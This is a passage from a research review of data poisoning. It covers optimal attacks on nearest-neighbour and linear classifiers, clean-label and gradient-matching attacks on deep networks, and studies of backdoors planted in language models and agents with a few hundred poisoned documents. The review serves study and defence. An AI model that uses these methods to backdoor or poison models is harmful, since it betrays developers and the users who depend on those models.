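εδ/(kγ),

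where ε is an accuracy that the attacker chooses. Every one of the k neighbours is at distance γ or less, so each ends up in a different cluster with a chance of at most ε/k. The chance of losing any of them is then at most ε. On average, no more than εn of the n points lose a neighbour, and for the rest the algorithm's choice of flips is the best possible. Its expected damage is therefore within εn errors of the optimum. The same argument works for a separate test set.

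An error of εn can be a lot. With 10,000 points and ε = 0.05 it is 500, so the guarantee is empty unless the best attack causes more than 500 errors. A smaller ε makes the guarantee more useful, but look at the running time:

n · 2^(2^O(d + k/ε)).

In a very easy case, with two dimensions, k = 1 and ε = 0.1, d + k/ε is 12. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the algorithm would need 2^4096 steps per point, or about 10^1233. The proof seems to need even more than the theorem states, because its bound on the size of a cluster has d multiplied by k/ε in the exponent rather than added to it. In this case, that bound allows more than 2^160 points in one cluster. Any real dataset would fit inside such a cluster, so trying every set of flips in the cluster would mean trying every possible set of flips.

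The algorithm is therefore impractical, and Ihara Centurion and colleagues report no experiments. The theorem shows that, with d, k and ε fixed, doubling the dataset only doubles the algorithm's running time, whereas trying every set of flips takes time exponential in n.

### What a near-optimal attack tells a defender

A successful attack gives the defender a lower bound on the possible damage, and an attack with a guarantee also gives an upper bound. Suppose the greedy attack on 1-NN captures 20 of 50 targets, and every search ran to the end. Those 20 are guaranteed to be at least 63% of the optimum, so no attack with the same budget can capture more than 31. With k = 5, the same result would give an upper bound of 94, which is uninformative because there are only 50 targets.

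For some simple models, the upper bound on an attack's damage can be much tighter. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies attacks on a straight-line fit that predicts where a key falls in a sorted list. Over 3,000 test cases, the known greedy attack was occasionally worse than the best one, so a defender relying on it would have underestimated the possible damage without noticing. The paper's upper bound was never more than 9.2% above the damage the best attack achieved, which leaves a defender with little need to find that attack.

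This kind of limit is weaker than a certificate for a particular prediction, because it doesn't show which targets are safe. But it covers a whole pool of targets at once and, unlike certificates for single predictions, accounts for the attacker having one budget for all of them.

### Is this special to nearest neighbours?

Finding the best poison is hard for other classifiers too, and sometimes harder. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and returns one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. It is about the simplest neural network, with no inner layers. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how few training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the training data after the flips and gives one chosen input the label the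 attacker wants. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

The proof uses a counterpart of the party problem called vertex cover, which asks for the smallest group that includes at least one member of every quarrelling pair. (In the example above, that's just Bob.) Each person becomes a training example labelled minus, and each pair becomes one labelled plus. The proof sets up the features so that the target can become a minus only if, for every pair, the attacker flips the label of at least one member or of the pair's own example. Flipping the pair's example instead of a member never saves a flip, so the minimum number of flips equals the size of the smallest such group.

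Here the attacker has only one target, a case that is trivial for k-NN. Flipping a label in k-NN changes one vote, so the attacker can count how many flips are needed. In a linear classifier, all the examples constrain the same weights, so the effect of one flip depends on the others. The training examples of a deep network also constrain shared weights, so the best poison is plausibly hard to find there too, but neither theorem proves this.

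Despite this hardness, Gupta and colleagues got useful answers. On 15 datasets, their program took under two minutes per test input to find a set of label flips that is sufficient by their definition, and under four minutes to prove a lower bound on the number of flips needed. In one case, flipping two labels was enough to make the classifier label a handwritten 0 as a 4.

The number of label flips known to be sufficient is often far larger than the number proven necessary. For a dataset of census records, the averages were 2,542 and 87. "Sufficient" means only that a suitable linear classifier exists, and ordinary training may not find it. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and retrained, the target got the desired label almost every time on several datasets, but only 17% of the time on the handwritten digits.

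### Why hardness is weak protection

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the proof uses unusual datasets in which balls are arranged around the origin so that certain triples only just fail to meet. In the synthetic tests with 32 dimensions, one insertion captured all ten targets, which is clearly optimal because no attack could do so with fewer.

An attacker doesn't need the optimum either. In the party example, an attacker who captures seven of the nine targets instead of eight does almost as well, despite not finding the longest guest list. The hardness proof also relies on the data having many dimensions, which is the setting where the attack did the most damage in practice. Reducing the number of dimensions limits the damage but makes the best attack easier to compute.

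*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that fast poisoning attacks exist against any deterministic learning algorithm if a random training set has some constant probability of producing a model that gets a particular input wrong. Even if that probability is only 1 in 1,000, an attacker can cause the error nearly every time by replacing about √m of the m training examples, which is on the order of a thousand in a million. The replacements all have correct labels, and the attacker can choose them as the data come in, without seeing later examples.

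"Fast" here means polynomial time. The attack runs the learning algorithm many times as a black box, which takes little compute for k-NN but could take far more for a large network. It also requires that the model sometimes get the input wrong when trained on clean data. Still, the theorem shows that computational hardness alone will not protect a learner that sometimes makes the mistake the attacker wants.

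Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, construct a learning task in which computational hardness protects the classifier. Small changes to a test input can fool it, but no fast attacker can find them without breaking standard cryptography. This result is about evasion rather than poisoning.

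## How do poisoning attacks on deep networks work, and how reliable are they?

Nobody knows how to compute the best poisoning attack on a deep network, so attackers use approximations. Some work very well in experiments, but their success depends on how the victim trains the network, what the attacker knows about it, and which input's prediction the attacker wants to change.

### A problem inside a problem

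Suppose an attacker wants a network to label one particular photograph of a bird, x, as "dog". Write D(P) for the training set once it contains the poison P. The attacker's problem is to

choose P to minimise ℓ(x, "dog"; θ*(P)),

where θ*(P) are the weights that minimise the average loss over D(P).

The loss ℓ is small when the network confidently classifies the bird x as a dog. The victim chooses θ* by training as usual, without considering x. In the usual clean-label version, P consists of slightly altered real training images. They make up at most about 1% of the training set, and no pixel value changes by more than 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker instead maximises the average loss over ordinary inputs.

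To improve P step by step, the attacker needs to know how θ* would move if one poisoned pixel changed slightly. For a support vector machine, the attacker can calculate this exactly, because the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and there is a formula for how the bottom of the bowl shifts. A deep network's loss has many low points, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the random order of the examples, neither of which the attacker knows.

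An attacker could look for the best poison by simulating a training run and working backwards through every step. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) estimate in *MetaPoison* that this would mean about 100,000 steps in their setting, with numerical errors that grow along the way. Even a perfect calculation would give the best poison only for that run, and the victim's run will be different. When the researchers optimised poison against a single network, it overfitted to that network's weights and failed on freshly initialised networks.

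### Putting poison beside the target

The simplest way around this is to assume that training won't change most of the network. That is often true, because people freeze an encoder that someone else has trained and train only a new last layer. The attacker can then work with fixed features.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced an attack of this kind called feature collision. It looks for a poisoned image p that minimises

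‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²,

where t is the target, b is an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants, and f gives an image's position in feature space. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps it looking like b, and β sets the balance. If b is a dog, a person will label p as "dog". The last layer then has to put p on the dog side of its boundary, and the target, which is in nearly the same place, usually ends up there too.

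This is the same as the k-NN attack, except that the poison is placed close to the target in feature space instead of input space. It is harder to spot than a mislabelled copy of the target, because an image can be close to the target in feature space and still look like an ordinary picture of a dog.

Shafahi and colleagues froze a network's features and trained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They attacked each of 1,099 test images in turn, using one poisoned image each time. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. A 5-NN classifier on the same features would have classified the target correctly despite the poisoned image if the target's other four neighbours had the right label. The trained layer was more fragile because it had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could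 fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate shouldn't be expected in general.

When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train, a single poisoned image no longer worked. The attack had exploited flaws in the network's early layers, and training corrected them. In feature space, the poisoned image moved back among the other images of its class, while the target stayed where it was. Training on the poison therefore changes the coordinates, whereas in k-NN they stay fixed when the attacker adds an example. The researchers restored the attack by using about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, but it succeeded only about 60% of the time when the aim was to have a bird classified as a dog.

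*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) loosens the requirement that each poisoned image collide with the target. Its Convex Polytope attack asks only that the target be a weighted average of the poisoned images in feature space:

f(t) ≈ c₁f(p₁) + … + c_m f(p_m), where the weights c are non-negative and add up to 1.

If a linear last layer classifies every poisoned image as a dog, it must also classify everything between them as a dog. A later version, Bullseye Polytope, aims to centre the poisoned images on the target. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) also describes poisoned images that surround the target, and proposes filtering out poisoned images by checking their neighbours.

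The polytope attack resembles an attack on k-NN less closely than feature collision does. Its poisoned images can be some distance from the target, and they would not affect k-NN's prediction if enough clean images were closer. The attack also relies on the network's last layer being linear, and k-NN has no such layer.

### Imitating the victim's training

When the victim trains a network from scratch, the attacker has to take some account of training. MetaPoison simulates only two training steps and adjusts the poison to reduce the attacker's loss after them. It does this on 24 networks at different stages of training, restarting each one when its training finishes, so the poison has to work at any stage and from many starting points.

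In 2020, Huang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 500 images, or 1% of the training set. They trained several kinds of network from scratch, and the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test.

In an experiment that started from a pretrained network, they also looked at where the poison lay in feature space. It wasn't next to the target, or even among the images of the target's class, but the target had still crossed the boundary after training. So an attack on a network doesn't have to put poison near the target in the original network's feature space.

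Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper approach. If the attacker could put the bird into the training set with the label "dog", its gradient would push the weights in the right direction at every step. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can alter real dog pictures until their combined gradient points the same way. Gradient matching minimises

1 − cos(g_target, g_poison),

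where g_target is the gradient that the mislabelled bird would produce and g_poison is the sum of the gradients that the poisoned images do produce. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The attacker needs only one trained network to compute this, and doesn't simulate any training.

Geiping and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5%, and the feature collision objective 1.25%. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with only 0.05% of the images poisoned. It took less than four GPU-hours, while they estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days. Success was lower against Google's commercial service, which they knew little about. The target image got the attacker's label in one of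 five training runs on a poisoned ImageNet.

They also prove that if the two gradients stay sufficiently aligned throughout training, and the training steps are small enough, every step the victim takes also lowers the attacker's loss. But the attack aligns the gradients for one set of weights, while the victim's network passes through thousands of others. When they measured the alignment during a training run on poisoned data, it stayed positive on average. The theorem is therefore a good explanation of why the attack works when it does, but an attacker can't use it to check beforehand that the attack will work.

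Backdoors such as BadNets can avoid the two-level problem because the attacker doesn't need to predict the final weights. The attacker only needs to supply mislabelled images with a trigger that is easy to learn. The same idea works on language models. Clean-label backdoors are harder to make. One kind, the hidden-trigger backdoor, also uses feature collision, but between normal-looking images and images that contain the trigger.

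Another approach is to compute the poison for an infinitely wide network, whose training follows a known formula, and then use that poison against an ordinary network.

### The common benchmark

By 2020 many papers were reporting high success rates, but their experiments differed too much to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four attacks in roughly their original settings, got success rates of 69–92%, and then changed the settings one at a time.

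Success rates often fell sharply when the training method or the target image changed. Most people who train image networks use data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. Augmentation cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, and that of Convex Polytope from 88% to 19%. When the target photograph was flipped left to right, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. This matters for attacks in the physical world, where a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. Some of the "clean-label" images were also visibly altered, and one poisoned image of a cat was unrecognisable.

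They then set up a common test with random targets, a pixel limit of 8 and 100 trials per attack. In the frozen-encoder version, the victim trains only a last layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images of which 25 are poisoned. In the from-scratch version, the victim trains a whole network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The poisoned share is 1% in both. These were the success rates:

| Attack | Frozen encoder, known to the attacker | Frozen encoder, unknown to the attacker | Trained from scratch |
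|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Most of Bullseye Polytope's success depended on knowing the network's exact feature space. Its success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% against a frozen encoder that the attacker didn't know. This makes sense, because images that surround the target in one network's feature space needn't do so in another's. Training from scratch therefore doesn't explain most of the fall from 85% to 2.3%.

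The from-scratch column also averages over three kinds of network, only one of which the attacker had access to. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes, the attacker knew what kind of network the victim would train from scratch, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time. Gradient matching managed 32%. (There were only 25 trials, so the order of the two could easily be luck.)

An attacker can also design poison for several kinds of network at once. In their own run of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Geiping and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, which they had used to make the poison, but only 8% of the time on VGG11, an older design. When they made the poison with a mixture of network types that included VGG11, the success rate on VGG11 rose to 35%.

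### Some targets are much easier than others

The success rate of targeted poisoning attacks can vary widely from one target to another. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes. They trained eight networks for each of these 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 59% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

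They then looked for a way to tell easy targets from hard ones without running an attack. Their main measure is how often networks trained on clean data label an image correctly, averaged over 100 training runs and the 40 passes through the data in each run. An image that networks get right early and consistently scores high and should be hard to poison. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest.

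More poison didn't make up the difference between hard and easy images. In a test with ten of each, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate on the hard images only from 64% to 73%. The rate on the easy images was already 70% with a poisoned share of 0.1%.

The gap between the groups is probably somewhat exaggerated. Xu and colleagues tested 9,000 combinations of an image and a wrong label across all ten classes. In 1,135 of them, a clean model already gave the image that label, so no poisoning was needed. They removed these cases from a later analysis, but apparently not from this comparison. The score is also much better at picking out extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. On TinyImageNet, the score didn't work consistently, and in some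 tests the supposedly easy images were the hardest to poison.

Still, average success rates over random targets seem to hide a lot of variation between targets. This is also true of k-NN, but there a defender can use the votes to work out how much poisoning each prediction can tolerate. For a network, Xu and colleagues offer a rough statistical guide, and attacks succeeded about half the time even on the images they rated as hard.

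### Lowering accuracy in general

Indiscriminate attacks on deep networks have been much less effective. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) tested existing attacks on the full MNIST dataset and found that adding 3% poison barely reduced accuracy. Flipping labels lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network (a type designed for images) by 0.01 percentage points. An attack that optimised each poisoned image lowered it by 0.09 points, after 2,153 hours (about three months) of computation.

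Many of the attacks worked poorly on deep networks because they had been designed for convex models. Some assumed that the attacker and the victim were optimising the same loss, which makes the problem easier but no longer reflects the damage on test data. Others made poisoned images one at a time, which is impractical when poisoning 3% of the dataset takes over a thousand images. Researchers had partly missed the problem because they tested on small subsets. Lu and colleagues found that larger training sets were harder to poison, even when the percentage of poisoned data was the same.

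One attack estimates how the poisoned images change the trained weights, and trains a second network to generate all of those images together. It was the strongest attack at the time, but it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 5.54 points.

A year later Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether networks were inherently hard to poison or the attacks were just poor. They took a trained network and overwrote its weights directly, which no poisoner can do, and found that changes of a similar size to those caused by poisoning could do far more damage. So they used the damaged weights as a goal. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, looks for poison that would make training settle at those weights. Training can settle only where the average gradient is zero, so the attack needs

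g_clean + ε · g_poison = 0,

where g_clean and g_poison are average gradients at the chosen weights and ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method cost. All the poisoning attacks added 3% poison.

| Model and dataset | Flipped labels | 2022 attack | 2023 attack | Overwriting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
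| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.5 | 2.8 | 23 | 71 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 0.05 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 20 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.01 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 25 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 22 |

Some of the improvement came from allowing poisoned inputs with values outside the range found in clean data. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poison to that range, the damage to the convolutional network fell from 9.6 points to 5.9, which is still five times the damage the 2022 attack achieved.

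Some weights are also provably unreachable without a lot of poison. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, shows why. Let w be the weights the attacker wants, and take the dot product of w with the gradient of each example's loss at w. For training to settle at w, these dot products must sum to zero. However extreme a poisoned example is, its dot product can't be lower than about −0.28. If the clean examples average +0.14, the attacker needs at least half as many poisoned examples as clean ones to cancel them.

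For deep networks, a similar condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. With ten classes, −0.28 becomes about −1.1, and for the damaged ResNet-18 weights the minimum amount of poison is roughly one poisoned image for every three clean ones. Yet in the table, an attack with 3% poison, a tenth of that minimum, still did well over half as much damage as those weights would have done. The theorem rules out only that exact set of weights, and others that are nearly as bad would still serve an attacker's purpose.

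### What attackers can prove

For convex models, there are attacks that provably reach their goal. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, start from a model that the attacker would like the victim to end up with. Their attack trains a model on the current data, finds the example on which that model's loss most exceeds the desired model's loss, adds it to the training set, and repeats. They measure how far apart two models are by the largest such gap on any possible example. After T poisoned examples, the gap is at most

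(α(T) + L_desired − L_clean) / (γT).

Here L_desired is the desired model's total loss on the clean data, L_clean is the total loss on the same data of the model that clean training would produce, and γ is a constant. An attacker therefore needs more poison to reach a desired model that fits the clean data badly. The term α(T) comes from the theory of online learning and, under suitable conditions, grows only as fast as log T. In that case, increasing the number of poisoned examples from 1,000 to 10,000 shrinks the bound by a factor of at least about 7.5. Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples that any attack needs to produce a given model.

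The proof doesn't cover deep networks because it requires a convex loss and assumes that the victim finds the best weights for the poisoned data. Training a deep network may stop at any of many local minima. Even for convex models, the theorem guarantees only that the attack will bring the victim's model close to the attacker's chosen target. Suya and colleagues choose that target with a heuristic, so it may not be the most damaging one. The greedy attack on k-NN does have a guarantee about the damage itself, at least when each search finishes.

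Neither the guarantee for gradient matching nor the minimum amount of poison needed to reach particular weights bounds the damage that a given amount of poison can do to a deep network.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Without such a limit, people test a defence by attacking it, which can badly mislead them. A common defence is to filter out unusual-looking examples before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that filters of this kind defeated every existing attack they tried. But none of those attacks was designed to get past a filter, so the results did not show that filtering works against attacks that are.

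They then built three attacks that did, and tested them against five filters. One filter removes any example that is too far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. An attacker can easily evade it by putting a handful of poisoned examples in the same place, so that each has close neighbours.

Koh and colleagues prove that this clustering need not weaken the attack for support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes. If the filters' limits are fixed and each allows a convex region, the attacker can replace any set of poisoned examples with a set no larger, stacked at just two points, one per class, and still produce the same model. The proof allows fractions of an example. To get past the other filters, the attacks search only among examples that those filters would accept.

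With the filters in place, 3% poison raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. These were linear models, so the results are weak evidence about deep networks. But Geiping and colleagues found that filters also worked poorly for deep networks. Their poisoned images were distributed much like clean ones in feature space, and filtering did little better than removing images at random.

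Deep networks have previously looked safer from poisoning than they were. Huang and colleagues recount that Muñoz-González and colleagues' attack didn't work on deep networks, which led them to conclude in 2017 that neural networks were more resilient than other learning algorithms. Within three years, MetaPoison and gradient matching succeeded against networks trained from scratch. Indiscriminate attacks on ResNet-18 also became more than twice as damaging within a year.

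## Do larger models and datasets need more poison?

An attacker seems to need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, however much clean text is in the training data. In the largest experiments so far, 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes. This pattern closely resembles k-NN with a fixed k, but the cause may well be different. The pattern also doesn't seem to hold for every kind of attack.

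### A share of the data or a number of documents

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A model's size is its number of weights, also called parameters.

Until 2025, researchers studying pretraining poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. In 2024, for instance, Zhang and colleagues used 0.1%. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models need more text. At that ratio, 0.1% of the training text is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, and 260 million tokens, or around 150,000 documents of typical length, for one with 13 billion. If attackers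 did need a fixed percentage, the size of the dataset would make large models considerably harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice as much text. Every training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

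The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it worked on models of every size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

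The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though its poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

The study tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so "near-constant" could include a rise in the minimum from just over 100 to 250. But the results do rule out faster growth, such as growth with the square root of dataset size. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so square-root growth would have raised the minimum by a factor of 6.6, from more than 100 documents to more than 660, and 250 would not have been enough.

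A bigger complication is that model size and dataset size mostly increased together. For any one model size, the amount of text varied only fourfold. Extra clean text might weaken the poison, and a larger model might learn more from each poisoned document, so the two effects could roughly cancel out.

Souly and colleagues also ran two experiments that kept the model the same. In one, they continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many the model had seen.

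In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the harmless instructions in the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result. However, the training set always contained exactly as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so the clean examples most similar to the poison never outnumbered it.

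Anthropic says the finding applies to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Nobody knows whether 250 documents would also be enough for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

### How far the number varies

Work from 2026 mostly supports measuring poison by the number of examples rather than their share of the training data, but the number needed depends heavily on the behaviour and the training method. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 161 fine-tuning runs, but fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a reliable backdoor from 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model.

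Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, provide figures for a rough check of whether larger models and datasets need more poison when it has no trigger. They pretrained models on text that favoured one company or product over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model preferred the favoured one. They report the poison as a share of the training tokens, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate the amount from the model's size. The table pairs a small model with a larger one that saw a similar amount of poison, which made up a tenth as large a share of its training tokens.

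| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |

The first two pairs match well but the third doesn't, so the amount of poison predicts the effect only roughly. It is still a better predictor than the poison's share of the training data. At a fixed share of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which saw 20 times as much poison.

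More complicated behaviours can need far more than 250 documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) take an unwanted action. One run used 2,500 short poisoned documents with about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 longer documents in the gibberish experiments contained. After all its training, a model with 4 billion parameters took the action at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of the prompts that contained the trigger. In a comparable run with 200 times as much poison, the figure was 20%.

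### Are larger models easier to poison?

To see what model size does on its own, one has to keep both the clean data and the poison the same. Hu and colleagues did this with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. With a trigger that can appear in ordinary requests, the attack succeeded on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts respectively. With a rare trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. (These figures again allow 32 tries per prompt. A success rate of about 8% on each try would be enough to produce the 92.7%.)

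Results from fine-tuning studies are less consistent. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poison meant to make models favour particular public figures worked for more of those figures in a model with 27 billion parameters than in versions with 12 or 4 billion. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that also found larger models more susceptible. But *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found "no consistent relationship to model size". In that study, ten poisoned examples in a training set of about 1,000 produced the planted behaviour 38.8% of the time on average.

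With the same amount of poison, larger models in these studies were about as easy to poison as smaller ones, or easier. Size may still help a model lose the effect later.

### Does clean training remove the effect?

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor matters more if it survives fine-tuning on clean data. Souly and colleagues didn't test this for the gibberish models, but they continued pretraining the language-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly it did so depended on how the poison had been spread through the data.

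Clean fine-tuning hardly helped in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. The attack on their 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning helped much more, especially in their largest model. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, it cut the shift in preference from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest.

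The difference may come from the behaviours. Clean fine-tuning can easily disturb a preference that affects every answer about Boeing, but a backdoor is active only after its trigger, which clean examples may never contain. This is only a guess, because the models also differed in size and training. Either way, relying on fine-tuning to clean up a poisoned model would be unwise.

### Is this the same as a fixed k?

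In k-NN with a fixed k, the number of poisoned examples needed stays at about k/2 because only the k nearest examples vote. A network has no k, and the near-constant number of poisoned examples it needs has a simpler explanation. If the trigger is a phrase that ordinary text almost never contains, adding more clean documents teaches the model almost nothing about what follows that phrase. The poison therefore has almost no contrary examples to outweigh, and there only needs to be enough of it for the model to learn what follows the trigger.

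Nearest-neighbour classifiers can also need only a constant number of poisoned examples, even without a fixed k. If an rNN classifier has no clean examples within distance r of an input, one poisoned example there determines the prediction, even with millions of clean examples further away. So a constant number could be enough because only a limited number of examples vote or because there are few or no clean examples nearby, and the experiments with rare triggers can't distinguish these explanations.

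An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by using a trigger that occurs in clean text, say in one document per million, followed by ordinary text. Researchers would keep model and dataset size fixed, vary only the number of clean documents with the trigger, and measure how much poison the backdoor needs. If the lack of competition explains the constant number, the amount of poison needed should rise with the number of clean uses. If the network has something like a fixed k, the amount should stay the same, because in k-NN well-placed poison determines the label no matter how many clean examples are slightly further away.

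Souly and colleagues didn't vary this. The figures from Graf and colleagues count slightly against the simpler explanation, because the web contains plenty of clean text about Boeing and Airbus, and the larger datasets included more of it. But the larger datasets were again used to train larger models, and much of that text probably doesn't compare the two companies directly.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theory of why networks might be more vulnerable than simpler learners. They analyse an attack on an idealised classifier, in which the attacker shifts some training inputs by a trigger and changes their labels. As the poisoned share π shrinks, the required trigger strength grows like π^(−1/2) if the classifier's features stay fixed during training, but only like π^(−1/4) if it can learn a feature that detects the trigger. Cutting the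 poison to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second.

Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, and it is in the sense that learning features makes small shares of poisoned data more dangerous. But under both formulas, a trigger of fixed strength still requires poisoning a fixed share of the data, so the theory doesn't explain why a constant number of poisoned examples would be enough.

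### When clean data strengthens the poison

In some experiments, adding clean examples made a fixed amount of poison more effective, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on votes among training examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" when the patch was added to them. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this rate to 60.5%.

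In the first training set, every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 was labelled "7", so the network could fit the data by learning those shapes and mostly ignoring the patch. In the clean images, the same shapes were not labelled "7". Only the patch then distinguished the poisoned images, so the network learned to rely on it.

An rNN classifier can't do this. The added images vote for "0" to "4", so they can never make "7" win a vote it was losing. (In k-NN they could help a little, by pushing out a neighbour with the correct label.)

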